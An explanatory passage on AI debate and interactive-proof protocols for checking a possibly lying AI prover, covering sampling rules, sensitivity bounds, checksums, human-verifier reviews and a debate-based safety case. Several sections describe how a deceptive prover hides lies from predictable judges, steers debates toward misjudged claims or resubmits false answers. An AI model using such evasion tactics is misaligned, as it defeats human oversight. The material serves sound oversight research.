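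Alice has the corresponding problem of spreading her lies so thinly that no single check is likely to find one. She gives weights to the sensitive blocks instead of the sub-claims. She makes the total weight as large as she can, but for each sub-claim, the blocks that contain it may have a combined weight of at most 1. Here she gives a weight of 1 to forged data and 1/2 to each pair of failed reanalyses, for a total of 2.5 again. Dividing the weights by 2.5 gives probabilities, so she lies about the data 40 percent of the time and about each pair of reanalyses 20 percent of the time. Every sub-claim is then false 40 percent of the time, so Bob can't have more than a 40 percent chance of finding a lie, whichever sub-claim he checks.

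The two totals are always equal by linear programming duality, so Bob's odds are the best possible against an Alice who knows them. The stability bound in prover-estimator debate is the same number, although in that protocol Bob rather than Alice spreads errors thinly.

The idea is older than AI debate. In *Quantum Certificate Complexity*, Aaronson studied a verifier that receives a claimed string of bits and may read only a few bits of the real one. The verifier must always accept if the claim is right, and must reject with probability at least 1/2 if a given function has a different value on the real string than on the claimed one. Aaronson analysed this as a game between a player who picks a bit to read and an opponent who picks the real string. Later, Tal and, independently, Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity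 measures* (2013) introduced fractional block sensitivity and found that it equals the number of bits Aaronson's verifier must read, up to a constant factor.

Sensitivity depends on Alice's marks as well as on the aggregator. If she says that a program is free of bugs because all eight of its functions are correct, each function is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is 8. If she says that the program has a bug and marks only the fourth function as faulty, her conclusion changes only if that mark is wrong. The fourth function gets a weight of 1, the others get 0, and Bob checks the fourth function every time. Under AND, a claim that nothing is wrong therefore takes more checking than a claim that a particular part is faulty.

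Bob's problem has a condition for each sensitive block, and *q* sub-claims can form up to 2<sup>*q*</sup> − 1 blocks. With ten sub-claims there are at most 1,023 conditions, which is easy for a computer to handle. With 99 there could be about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup>, far too many to list. Bob can avoid this difficulty when the aggregator is a majority vote, because all inputs to a majority vote count equally and he can give the same weight to every sub-claim that Alice marks as favourable. With an irregular aggregator of 99 inputs, he might be unable to calculate the odds.

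### The chance of catching a lie

The proof takes one level at a time. Suppose the claim that Alice is defending at some level is false. If she had marked every sub-claim correctly, the aggregator would have returned the truth, and she would have lost in step 1. So some of her marks are wrong, and since those sub-claims form a sensitive block, their weights add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ, or she would have lost in step 2. The probability that Bob draws a wrongly marked sub-claim is therefore

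(weight of the wrong marks) / (total weight) ≥ 1/ρ.

If Bob draws one, Alice has to defend a false answer at the next level, where the same argument applies. The argument holds whatever happened at earlier levels, so she gains nothing by adapting her breakdown to his draws. After *d* levels, the probability that she has already lost or is still defending something false is at least (1/ρ)<sup>*d*</sup>, or ρ<sup>−*d*</sup>. If she is still defending something false, the human contradicts her.

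An honest Alice wins every run if, at each level, she can find a breakdown within the limit and mark all its sub-claims correctly. A single loss therefore shows that her answer was false, and about 3ρ<sup>*d*</sup> runs are enough to catch a false answer 95 percent of the time.

### Ninety-nine papers

Li and colleagues illustrate the rule with an AI agent that does social-science research and defends a statistical assumption on the grounds that most published papers favour it. Suppose Alice marks 66 of 99 papers as favourable and the other 33 as unfavourable.

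A majority of the 99 papers is 50. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers are really favourable, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 favourable marks are wrong. Any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive block, so Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17. He gives the other 33 a weight of 0, because a mistake there would only have understated her case. The total weight is 66/17, or about 3.88. Bob draws uniformly from the 66 and catches a lie with probability at least 17/66, or about 26 percent. Li and colleagues give the round figures of 1/4 and ρ = 4, which are the values for a very large literature with the same two-thirds split.

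Suppose the debate has three levels, so that each paper's standing rests on 99 further sub-claims with the same split, and each of those on 99 more. The full tree has 970,299 claims at the bottom. One run catches a lie with probability at least (17/66)<sup>3</sup>, or about 1.7 percent, so 174 runs, each ending with one question to a human, catch it 95 percent of the time.

The result depends heavily on how lopsided Alice's marks are:

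| Papers marked favourable at each level | Wrong marks a lie needs | Sensitivity | Runs for 95% detection, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 | 22 |
| 75 | 26 | 2.88 | 71 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.88 | 174 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.17 | about 2,300 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | about 374,000 |

With 50 favourable papers, one wrong mark is enough to overturn the conclusion, so the majority vote is as fragile as an AND over those 50 papers. If the limit is 4, Alice loses in step 2, before anyone has looked at a paper, even if exactly 50 papers really are favourable. She can avoid this only by finding a different argument for the same conclusion. Li and colleagues defend this as a natural restriction, because an argument that depends on every one of many imprecise human judgments deserves suspicion. Developers can choose a higher limit, but it requires more runs. At three levels, 95 percent detection requires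 191 runs with a limit of 4 and about 3,000 with a limit of 10.

One fragile step doesn't ruin an otherwise robust argument. Suppose the middle level is an AND of eight sub-claims and the levels above and below it are majority votes with 66 favourable marks each. The chance of catching a lie is then 17/66 × 1/8 × 17/66, or about 1 in 121, and 360 runs give 95 percent detection. The general theorem guarantees only 1 in 512, because the sensitivity limit must be at least 8 to cover this argument, but the proof also works with each level's actual sensitivity.

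### Where the guarantee stops

A conclusion that rests on 66 favourable papers still holds with 16 wrong marks, but a single wrong mark can defeat an honest Alice. Suppose her only mistake is to mark one flawed paper as favourable. Bob draws that paper in one run out of 66 on average, and if she then has to concede, she loses the run. Over 174 runs, she has a 93 percent chance of losing at least once, and one loss is enough for her true conclusion to be judged false.

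Counting losses instead of condemning Alice for the first one hardly helps, because an honest Alice loses about 1.5 percent of runs and a liar who hides well loses about 1.7 percent. Human errors cause the same problem. If people misjudge one true claim in a hundred at the bottom of the tree, an Alice who makes no mistakes still loses about 1 percent of her runs. The theorem rules out both problems by assumption, since it takes human judgment as the standard of truth and requires an honest Alice to answer every sub-claim correctly. This requirement is severe in a deep debate, because the rate of honest losses must stay well below ρ<sup>−*d*</sup>.

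Random sampling also can't detect a lie outside the sub-claims. Alice might mark all 99 papers correctly but leave out 40 others that contradict them. Li and colleagues require the aggregator to reject any breakdown that doesn't clearly settle the claim, and they require that humans can easily verify this property. That may be hard, as suggested by their own example of a researcher who calculates hundreds of statistics for different groups and then picks the most surprising one to analyse, which they say researchers shouldn't do. The sub-claims in a paper written this way might all be true, and only someone who asked what was missing would object to the breakdown.

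### A fixed list of checks

A verifier could check the same sub-claims every time, without randomness. *Certificate complexity* is the size of the shortest list that works. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes it as the smallest set that overlaps every sensitive block, and the fractional version as spreading weight over the elements so that every block receives a total of at least 1. Bob's weights are this fractional version, whereas a fixed list requires every weight to be 0 or 1.

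For Alice's 66 favourable papers, the list must have 50 entries. If it had only 49, the other 17 papers would form an unchecked sensitive block. Reading all 50 always catches a lie, but eleven random draws catch one 96 percent of the time. The gap in the number of checks widens with depth. Over three levels, the fixed list grows to 50<sup>3</sup> = 125,000 claims, while 174 random runs are enough for 95 percent detection.

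Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, place the fractional measure between two simpler ones. It is at least the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap, and at most the length of the shortest fixed list. In the trial example, the fractional value is 2.5. The data and one pair of reanalyses make two separate blocks, and the shortest fixed list has three entries, the data and any two reanalyses.

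### Why no protocol needs far fewer queries

No other selection rule can improve much on ρ<sup>*d*</sup> queries if human judgment is a black box. Li and colleagues prove this for a powerful checker that combines Bob and the judge. It can read the whole tree of claims, exchange messages with Alice, and choose each oracle query after seeing the answers to earlier ones. They measure its success by its *advantage*, which is the probability that it accepts when the conclusion is true minus the probability that it accepts when the conclusion is false.

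If every claim in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then any checker that asks *m* questions has an advantage of at most *m*/ρ<sup>*d*</sup> against some false version of the tree. Suppose that in the tree of papers, every true claim rests on 66 favourable and 33 unfavourable sub-claims, and every false claim on the reverse. Then ρ<sup>*d*</sup> is about 58.5. A checker that always accepts the truth and catches a lie 95 percent of the time needs an advantage of 0.95, so it must ask at least 56 questions. Bob, who draws at random, asks 174, about three times as many.

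The proof finds a sensitive block of bottom claims that the checker rarely asks about. When the conclusion is true, the checker asks about each bottom claim with some probability, and these probabilities add up to at most *m*. Let *R* be the sensitivity of the whole tree's conclusion to the answers at the bottom. Suppose Alice picks a sensitive block at random, using the weights that spread her lies as thinly as possible. Each bottom claim then falls inside her block with probability at most 1/*R*, so the checker's probabilities inside the block add up to at most *m*/*R* on average. At least one block has a total no higher than this average.

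Reversing the human's answer to every claim in that block, and leaving all other answers alone, makes the conclusion false. The checker can detect this change only if it asks about a claim in the block, which it does with probability at most *m*/*R*.

The remaining step is to show that *R* is at least ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. However the checker divides its attention, some sensitive block of the top claim's sub-claims gets at most a 1/ρ share. Each sub-claim in that block has a sensitive block beneath it that gets at most 1/ρ of that sub-claim's share. Repeating this down to the bottom gives a set of claims that reverses the conclusion and receives at most a ρ<sup>−*d*</sup> share of the attention. Li and colleagues note that Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan's composition theory, which concerns functions built out of other functions, leads to a bound of the same size.

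The proof assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different. If every sub-claim under an AND depended on the same question, one answer would settle them all. The proof also assumes that each answer gives the checker no information about the others, but real human judgments are seldom so unrelated. Someone who rejects one paper because of its statistical method will probably reject the next paper that uses the same method. A protocol that exploited such regularities could beat the bound. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress needs either a weaker black-box assumption or a way for Bob to exploit Alice's computational limits. They doubt that progress will come from the algebra behind IP = PSPACE, which would require something like reading the code of human judgment.

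The bound counts Bob's questions together with the judge's, so people don't have to answer all ρ<sup>*d*</sup> questions. Bob could use his own predictions of human answers in all 174 runs, and ask a human only when he disagreed with Alice at the bottom of the tree. One human answer would then be enough. Doubly-efficient debate also needs only one, but Li and colleagues point out that the debaters' work there grows with the full size of the tree, *q<sup>d</sup>*. Sampling also reduces the debaters' work, as long as ρ is much smaller than *q*.

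### The cost of a predictable judge

The same mathematics shows how Alice can exploit a judge who chooses by hunch. Suppose a human picks the paper to check and opens only the 20 best-known papers in the field. Alice can mark those 20 correctly and put all her wrong marks among the other 79, so the judge finds nothing wrong however many times the debate runs. She always has enough papers to lie about. If her conclusion is false, at least 50 of the 99 papers are unfavourable. At most 20 of those are well known, which leaves at least 30 obscure ones, and she may need to mismark only 17.

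Less rigid habits in choosing what to check do the judge less harm. In the following table, Alice marks 66 papers as favourable, and 20 of them are well known. She knows how the judge chooses which papers to check.

| How the judge chooses among the 66 | Chance of catching a lie, one level | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 25.8% | 1 in 59 |
| Each well-known paper is twice as likely as each other paper | 19.8% | 1 in 129 |
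| A well-known paper half the time, uniformly half the time | 12.9% | 1 in 468 |
| Only well-known papers | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the well-known papers have a combined weight of 40 and the others 46, so the judge has a 17/86 chance of picking one of the 17 wrong marks among the others. In the third row, the judge samples at half the uniform rate at each level, which comes to an eighth of the uniform rate over three levels. A 95 percent chance of detection then takes about 1,400 runs instead of 174.

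Hunches can still be useful. Suppose an untrained Alice doesn't know the judge's habits, and the judge's instinct picks a wrongly marked paper 60 percent of the time. A judge who follows instinct half the time and draws uniformly otherwise then succeeds about 43 percent of the time at each level, or 7.9 percent over three levels, compared with 1.7 percent for uniform draws alone. If Alice later learns the habits, the judge falls back to the third row of the table instead of the fourth. Mixing in random draws therefore gives the judge some protection if Alice learns the habits, but how much it lowers the success rate before then depends on how good the judge's instincts are.

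A majority vote tolerates more unchecked sub-claims than AND does. Under AND, Alice is safe if there is even one sub-claim that the judge never checks. With 66 favourable marks, a judge can ignore 16 papers and still have some chance of catching Alice, because at least one of the 17 wrong marks must be on another paper. If the judge draws uniformly from the remaining 50, that chance is 2 percent. If the judge ignores 17 papers, it is zero.

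Several judges can make up for gaps in one another's knowledge only if those gaps differ. If three judges each know a different 20 of the 66 papers, together they cover 60, so Alice can hide at most six of her 17 wrong marks. A judge picked at random for each run then catches her with a probability of at least 11/60, or about 18 percent. If all three know the same 20 papers, they do no better than one judge.

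### From average to individual questions

To rely on either prover-estimator debate or random sampling, a truthful Alice needs a stable argument whose sub-claims she can answer. Prover-estimator debate limits only the overall share of wrong answers, which could all concern the same important subject. With random sampling, every false answer loses at least ρ<sup>−*d*</sup> of its runs, so Alice has no safe group of questions to lie about. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had thought that an average guarantee was necessary, but the newer sampling protocol gives the stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. All four researchers behind it also co-wrote the revised prover-estimator paper, which has six authors.

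Bob's part is also much simpler, because he solves a linear program and draws a number instead of fitting his strategy to Alice's. Li and colleagues describe honest play as a *dominant strategy* for both debaters, meaning neither has a reason to depart from it, whatever the other does.

For Bob, this is true only over enough runs. In a single run, if he knows where the flaw is, he does better to name it than to draw at random. If training rewards him for individual wins, he may learn to check where Alice has lied in the past, and she may learn to lie somewhere else. The guarantee applies only to random draws, not to habits he learns in training.

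The protocol also doesn't make the training signal stronger. In the three-level debate about papers, a liar who hides well still wins more than 98 percent of runs, while an honest Alice wins all of them. Training has to detect that small difference or combine many runs into each reward.

Bob's habits would matter less if the verifier drew the sub-claim instead. Bob's odds come from the aggregator and the marks Alice has already written down. The verifier can see both, so it could solve the linear program and make the draw. This would also stop a dishonest Bob from steering the debate towards questions he expects the human to get wrong.

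## Theorems where the verifier picks its own checks

Bob may be unnecessary if the verifier can draw the sub-claim itself, and two papers from 2026 leave him out. In both, Alice makes a claim and answers questions about it, and the verifier decides what to examine. In Chen and colleagues' paper, the verifier is still an algorithm that asks people a few questions. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, by Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, the verifier is a person who chooses the questions, checks the answers and sometimes makes a mistake.

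### A claim that one prover can't prove

Verifying some claims requires an opposing prover. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 result of Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, who proved that no single-prover proof works for every computation that consults an oracle. Suppose a program asks people 10,000 yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of yeses is odd. Alice can defend the wrong output by picking a question at random and doing exactly what an honest prover would do if people had answered it the other way. Her messages don't reveal the lie, so the verifier can catch her only by asking people that question. If it asks 100 of the 10,000, it has a 1 percent chance of catching her. Bob could compare her full record with his own and identify the question, and one human answer would then show who is right.

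Chen and colleagues avoid such cases by requiring the computation to be *ε-robust*, meaning that its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. If a program asks 10,000 questions and tolerates errors in 1 percent of the answers, Alice has to misreport more than 100 answers to defend a wrong output. A verifier that checks *q* answers at random then misses all her lies with probability at most (1 − ε)<sup>*q*</sup>. This bound is about 13 percent with 200 checks and just under 5 percent with 299, regardless of how many questions the program asks.

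Uniform draws suffice because a robust conclusion has a low fractional block sensitivity, below 1/ε if no question depends on an earlier answer. In the sampling protocol, Alice's marks determine this sensitivity, and she loses if her argument is so fragile that the sensitivity is too high. The single-prover verifier instead has to assume the value of ε, and the definition requires robustness on every input. A majority vote over 99 papers meets this requirement only if the papers never split closely on any question the program handles.

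Suppose a developer wrongly assumes that the vote would come out the same even if 10 percent of the answers were wrong, and the verifier makes 20 checks. If the papers split 50 to 49 against Alice's claim, she can reverse the result by misreporting only one, and the verifier catches her 18 percent of the time. A fragile argument therefore lets a false claim through here, whereas in the sampling protocol it makes a truthful Alice lose.

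Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption when the oracle is human judgment. People make mistakes, so an output that a few mistakes can reverse means little. They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. They leave the theory of how to do this to future work.

Repeating each judgment doesn't by itself raise ε. Suppose a conclusion needs 1,000 judgments all to be favourable, so one false answer in 1,000 can change it. If five people make each judgment, the program collects 5,000 answers, and Alice can change the conclusion by misreporting three of the five answers to a single judgment. That is 0.06 percent of the answers, compared with 0.1 percent before. Asking more people protects the conclusion against random errors, but Alice can concentrate her lies on one judgment.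 Raising ε requires the conclusion to rest on separate lines of evidence, so that losing one of them doesn't overturn it.

### Checking the questions as well as the answers

A spot check has to establish both that people agree with Alice's answer and that the program asked that question. Suppose the verifier draws position 6,203 in the record of a literature review. Alice sends the question of whether a certain study has a clear methodological flaw, along with the answer "no". A person looks at the study and agrees. But the program might have asked about a different, obviously flawed study at that position, and Alice might have substituted a sound one. To find out which question belongs there, the verifier might have to run the program up to that point, which is the work it was trying to avoid.

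The problem is manageable if the program fixes all its questions before it receives any answers. Working out the questions then involves no human judgment, so Alice can prove that she did it correctly using the algebraic methods that come from sumcheck. Chen and colleagues combine such a proof with an *interactive proof of proximity*, in which the verifier reads only a few positions of a long record and rejects any record that is far from an acceptable one. The protocol has three parts:

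1. Alice and the verifier run the proof of proximity on the claim that her record of questions and answers leads the program to output yes. It ends with a list of positions that the verifier wants to read.
2. Alice sends the entries at those positions, and people answer each question again.
3. Alice proves that the program really asks those questions.

Many programs choose later questions based on earlier answers. In a two-level review, for example, people might first say which of 1,000 papers are relevant and then judge the methods of each relevant paper. The second level's questions depend on human judgment, so the purely algebraic proof in part 3 no longer works.

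Repeating the proof of proximity one level down doesn't fix this, because Alice would show only that the second level's questions follow from a record of relevance judgments that is at least nearly right. She could still give one false answer that drops a relevant paper near the top of the list, which would move every later paper up a place and change hundreds of questions. Many records are nearly right, and each gives a different list. Alice can choose among them after she hears which positions the verifier wants to read.

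### Checksums

Alice therefore has to commit herself at the start of the protocol, before the questioning, by sending a short *checksum* of each level's record, a few numbers computed from all its entries. Chen and colleagues build the checksums from error-correcting codes so that any two different records that are both close to the truth have different checksums. At most one such record can then match the checksum she sent.

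Suppose, for example, that a level has four answers, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and Alice could change one of them without being caught. The checksum has two parts, each a remainder after division by 7. The first part uses the sum of the answers, and the second uses the sum after multiplying each answer by its position.

| Record | Sum | Sum weighted by position |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 1 (true) | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
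| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 4 |

All five checksums differ, so once she has sent a checksum, she can't switch to another of these records. The record 0, 1, 1, 0 has the same checksum as 1, 0, 0, 1, but it differs from the truth in three places, and the spot checks are meant to catch records that far off. The real checksums follow the same pattern, with two numbers for every change they have to allow for.

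The verifier then works backwards from the last level. At each level, Alice proves that her record leads to the questions already sampled at later levels and that it matches her checksum. People answer a few of that level's questions. The first level's questions depend only on the program's input, so the algebraic proof covers them.

A simpler version uses cryptography. Alice sends a short hash of her whole record, which lets her later reveal any single entry and prove that it was in the record when she sent the hash. She then uses Kilian's 1992 method to prove that she knows a record that fits the hash and makes the program ask exactly the recorded questions and output yes. This proof involves no human judgment, because the answers are already in the record. She can still lie only about what people would say. The verifier draws 2/ε positions at random, Alice reveals the entries there, and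 people answer the questions. If ε is 1 percent, that takes 200 human answers.

| Protocol | Human answers needed | Rounds | Works against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions fixed in advance | *σ*/ε | *D* | Any Alice |
| Questions in *d* levels | *σd*/ε | *dD* | Any Alice |
| Hash of the record | 1/ε | A constant number | An Alice limited to polynomial time |

The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. *D* is the depth of the program written as a circuit, and in the first two protocols a false claim passes with probability at most 2<sup>−*σ*</sup>. These two protocols save human effort, but the verifier's computing time still grows with the number of questions in the program multiplied by ε and *D*. With a million questions and an ε of 1 percent, that product is 10,000 times *D*. The hash version avoids this growth.

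### One wrong human answer

Robustness protects the conclusion from occasional human mistakes, but those mistakes can still get an honest Alice rejected. In the hash protocol, the verifier rejects as soon as one human answer differs from her record. If people get 1 percent of the questions wrong, an Alice whose record is perfect passes 200 checks only 13 percent of the time.

A verifier could tolerate a few mismatches instead. Suppose the computation still gives the right result when 5 percent of the answers are wrong, people answer 1 percent of questions wrong at random, and the verifier rejects only if it finds six or more mismatches in 200 checks. An honest Alice then fails less than 2 percent of the time, and a lying Alice passes at most about 6 percent of the time. The same idea hardly helped in the sampling protocol, where honest and dishonest debaters lost nearly equal shares of their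 runs. It works here because the computation tolerates a much higher error rate than people have, although mistakes that Alice can predict would narrow the gap.

### An oracle with a formula

Chen and colleagues also consider oracles whose answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial. In this case, the computation can be arbitrarily fragile, and the verifier needs only one oracle query.

Alice writes two polynomials, *G* and *F*. The value of *G* at each whole number *i* is the program's *i*th question, and *F* should give the oracle's answer to *G*'s question at every point of the field. She commits to both and proves that the program outputs yes when it receives *F*'s answers to its questions. The verifier draws a random point *u*, has Alice reveal *G*(*u*) and *F*(*u*), and asks the oracle whether *F*(*u*) is the right answer to *G*(*u*). If *F* is wrong at any point of a large field,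 it is wrong at almost all of them, as with the lines in sumcheck.

Any database of bits can be turned into such an oracle, so this protocol could check a model's work on a large collection of documents. A trusted server holding the whole database could evaluate the polynomial at a random point. People can't do this, which is also why sumcheck doesn't work with human judgment. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. Human judgment might be such an oracle, but nobody has shown that it is.

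### The case against Bob

Of debate's assumptions about its two models, Chen and colleagues worry most about the assumption that one model tells the truth, because that assumption depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

Defenders of debate have a partial answer. Their theorems show that honesty is the winning strategy, rather than assuming that one debater is honest, and training is supposed to find that strategy. Training copies of one model against each other keeps them evenly matched, but the copies may miss the same kind of flaw. Bob would then never point to such a flaw, whereas a random check is as likely to land on it as on any other flaw.

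The stronger argument for debate is that it covers more tasks. If one step in 10,000 is wrong, a capable Bob needs only one human answer, and the task doesn't have to be robust. Bob can also challenge a plan that Alice devised herself. The single-prover protocols require the verifier to have a description of the program in advance. Chen and colleagues list tasks that people don't know how to do as an open problem, and they leave the question of which realistic oversight tasks are robust to experiment. Removing Bob therefore replaces an assumption about the second model with one about the task, and neither has been tested well enough to say which is safer.

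### A person as the verifier

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* is about a person deciding alone whether to accept a language model's answer. In Zhang and colleagues' main example, an organizer reviews a conference schedule that the model, in Alice's role, claims has no conflicts. The organizer asks whether a speaker called Lee can attend both of her sessions, and the model points to the two entries. Her panel starts 15 minutes before her keynote ends, so the claim is false.

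One failed check is enough to reject a claim. The harder question is how many passed checks justify accepting it. The protocol keeps a running score that starts at 1:

1. The reviewer picks a question, and the model supplies the details needed to check it.
2. If the check fails, the review ends in rejection.
3. If it passes, the score is divided by *q̄*, the highest probability with which a false claim could pass that check.
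4. The reviewer accepts once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable risk of accepting a false claim. With a risk of 5 percent, the target is 20.
5. If the reviewer runs out of rounds first, the result is also rejection.

Suppose a false claim passes each check half the time. The score then doubles or drops to zero with equal probability, so on average it stays at 1. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair or unfavourable games, and who has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The risk of accepting a false claim is therefore at most δ, whatever the model says and however it adapts to earlier questions. Questions that only ask for clarification use up rounds but leave the score unchanged.

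Human error enters through *q̄*. Suppose a correctly performed check passes a false claim with probability at most *q*, and the reviewer performs it correctly with probability at least *c*. Then

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

A less reliable reviewer has a higher *q̄* and gains less from each pass. The second guarantee is that a true claim survives each round with probability at least *ac*, where *a* is the lowest probability that an honest model answers adequately. The claim is accepted with probability at least the product of these bounds over all the rounds needed.

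### Reference checks

The value of *q* has to hold against any strategy the model might use, so it can't come from the reviewer's sense of what looks suspicious. Zhang and colleagues get it from *reference checks*, which have a known chance of exposing a false claim. In the schedule, the organizer lists every requirement before the conversation begins and draws one uniformly at random. If the list has *J* requirements and the claim is false, the draw selects a violated one with probability at least 1/*J*.

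The organizer may still follow hunches. Before each round, a fixed probability decides whether the next check is drawn at random or chosen by the organizer, and the model can't see which it is. The theorem gives credit only for random checks, so if they make up a fifth of the total, each passed check counts only as much as a one-in-five chance of being random justifies. The organizer's own questions may find a conflict sooner, but they can't reduce the number of passed checks needed for acceptance unless someone can prove how often they would catch a model that has learned to anticipate them.

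This means acceptance takes many checks. A schedule of ten sessions has 100 requirements, one on availability for each session and two for each of the 45 pairs. Suppose the organizer performs 90 percent of checks correctly and tolerates a 5 percent risk of wrongly accepting a schedule. If every question is a random draw, acceptance takes 332 passed checks. If only a fifth of the questions are, it takes 1,663, and the theorem's guaranteed probability of accepting a true claim falls to 0.9<sup>1663</sup>, which is effectively zero. Checking all 100 requirements once would be far quicker.

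### Twenty requirements

The same thing happens with a shorter list. Suppose a schedule has 20 requirements and, if the claim is false, exactly one conflict. A random draw misses the conflict with probability 19/20. The chance of missing it every time is 5.1 percent after 58 draws and 4.8 percent after 59, so the organizer needs 59 passed checks to bring the risk below 5 percent. That is almost three times the number of requirements. Drawing without repeats would take all 20, because 19 draws still leave a risk of exactly 5 percent.

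Now suppose the organizer slips on 2 percent of the checks. If every slip on a sound schedule looks like a conflict, a true claim survives 59 checks only about 30 percent of the time. Slips can also hide a real conflict, which raises the number of passes needed to 60. Reading the whole list is better on both counts:

| Review, with a 2 percent slip rate | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
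|---|---|---|
| 60 random draws with repeats | 4.9% | 30% |
| Each of the 20 requirements once | 2% | 67% |

Random checks become worthwhile when a false claim has to be wrong in many places. If at least a quarter of the requirements fail whenever the claim is false, 11 checks are enough, whether the list has 20 requirements or 20,000, and a true claim still passes 80 percent of the time. With this reviewer's slip rate, a twelfth check would bring the guarantee for true claims below 80 percent. Because the number of checks is limited, each one has to be good at finding errors.

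The limits chosen for the two kinds of error therefore set a minimum number of checks, needed to reject enough false claims, and a maximum, beyond which too many true claims are rejected. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, each check catches at least 80 percent of false claims, and the reviewer's reliability starts at 98.5 percent and falls by 0.1 percentage points each round. If at most 10 percent of false claims may be accepted and at most 20 percent of true ones rejected, any review of 2 to 11 checks is acceptable. In the examples with one conflict, no review length is acceptable.

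### Effort, load and fatigue

A longer review also tires the reviewer. Zhang and colleagues treat fatigue as a limit on the number of rounds, and model the reliability of each check as

*c* = *f*(effort, expertise) × *e*<sup>−load/*r*</sup>.

Here *f* rises with effort and expertise. The load is how much the reviewer has to read and keep in mind, and *r* is larger for experts, who are less affected by a given load. The reviewer's total effort is fixed, so splitting a review into more checks leaves less for each. It also gives a true claim more chances to fail, so splitting helps only if every small check is much easier than the large one.

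The example is a claim about the product of two 20-by-20 matrices. The reviewer can multiply them out, which exposes any error if done correctly, or use a test that Freivalds published in 1977. The test multiplies both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results. This takes much less work and exposes a wrong product at least half the time. The target is to accept a false product at most 5 percent of the time and a true one at least 90 percent of the time.

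| Review | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

In the model, the reviewer gets the full multiplication wrong 6.2 percent of the time, so it misses the first target. But the loads in this example are assumptions. If the full multiplication had half the load, it would meet both targets and splitting it would have no advantage.

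No people took part in the research, and the paper's simulations used only language models, so human reliability remains unmeasured. The theorem needs a value of *c* that holds after every possible conversation, including one in which the model gives accurate answers but lays them out so that they are hard to check. Giving volunteers some checks and recording how many they get right would only produce an average over ordinary conversations, which isn't enough to establish that value.

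The guarantee also covers only one review of one fixed claim. If the model answers a rejection with a revised schedule, a new review begins. If it submits 14 false versions in a row and each has a 5 percent chance of acceptance, the organizer will accept at least one about half the time.

### Which questions reach the human

Developers who rely on debate also need an estimate of human reliability. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a company could argue that an AI agent doing research for it won't sabotage the work. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. The paper's safety case relies on prover-estimator debate to train the agent to be honest. One of its key assumptions is "good human input", which means that human judgments, or a model's imitation of them, must reward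 correct answers reliably enough "over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries".

The selection rule determines that distribution. Suppose people would judge 99 percent of the claims at the bottom of a tree correctly. If they see a randomly chosen claim, they are wrong 1 percent of the time, and a developer can measure this in advance by testing them on a random sample. But if a debater chooses the claim, as Alice does in prover-estimator debate, a dishonest debater can lead the debate to the claims that people misjudge. The same people may then be wrong most of the time in actual debates.

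Buhl and colleagues limit the risk by excluding value judgments and keeping to technical questions about AI research, where they expect people to have less systematic bias. This reduces the number of misjudged claims but doesn't change who selects among them. The single-prover protocols give Alice much less influence, because the program determines the questions and the verifier draws from them at random. Test results should then carry over to real use if the test questions come from the same program.

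Even rare human errors may do disproportionate damage in training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn from the verdicts how the judge decides. It counts a mistake each time the proposed answer is wrong. For any constant *d* greater than 1, it constructs problems on which the best deterministic learner makes *d* mistakes in total if the judge is always right. If the judge decides *k* debates wrongly, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to *d* times *k* for every learner.

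In ordinary online learning, where the learner eventually sees the correct answers, *k* wrong labels add only about *k* mistakes plus a smaller term. A learner in a debate sees only the verdict, so it can't easily tell which verdicts to ignore. If *d* is 10 and the judge is wrong in 1 percent of debates, the model could be wrong in 10 percent of its answers, up to a constant factor. Lechner and colleagues chose these problems to be difficult, and real ones may be easier. Still, a developer who has measured the judge's error rate can't assume that the trained model's error rate will be close to it.

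## Human trials of recursive debate

In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI and the non-profit research organization Ought ran debates with only human participants. Machine-learning systems couldn't yet reason well about open-ended questions, so experts stood in for the AI systems, and people who knew less acted as judges. At the time, the theory of debate consisted mainly of the 2018 PSPACE theorem. The researchers found problems that later protocols are designed to solve, and they changed the selection rule several times during the trials.

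### Judges who chose the questions

Ought began by letting the judge decide what to examine. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes trials in which a judge had to say what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read only 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review gave different answers, one honest and one meant to mislead. They couldn't misquote the review. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Each question produced two competing answers, and a new judge chose between them in the same way, until some judge could decide without asking anything.

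Ought expected players to discover good questions by trying to win, but they didn't. Most of their strategies worked only for the rules of the game or this kind of review, and Ought's staff also found it hard to devise better ones. One proposal was for the judge to always ask the experts how to choose between the two answers and then follow that procedure, which would have left much of the choice to the experts.

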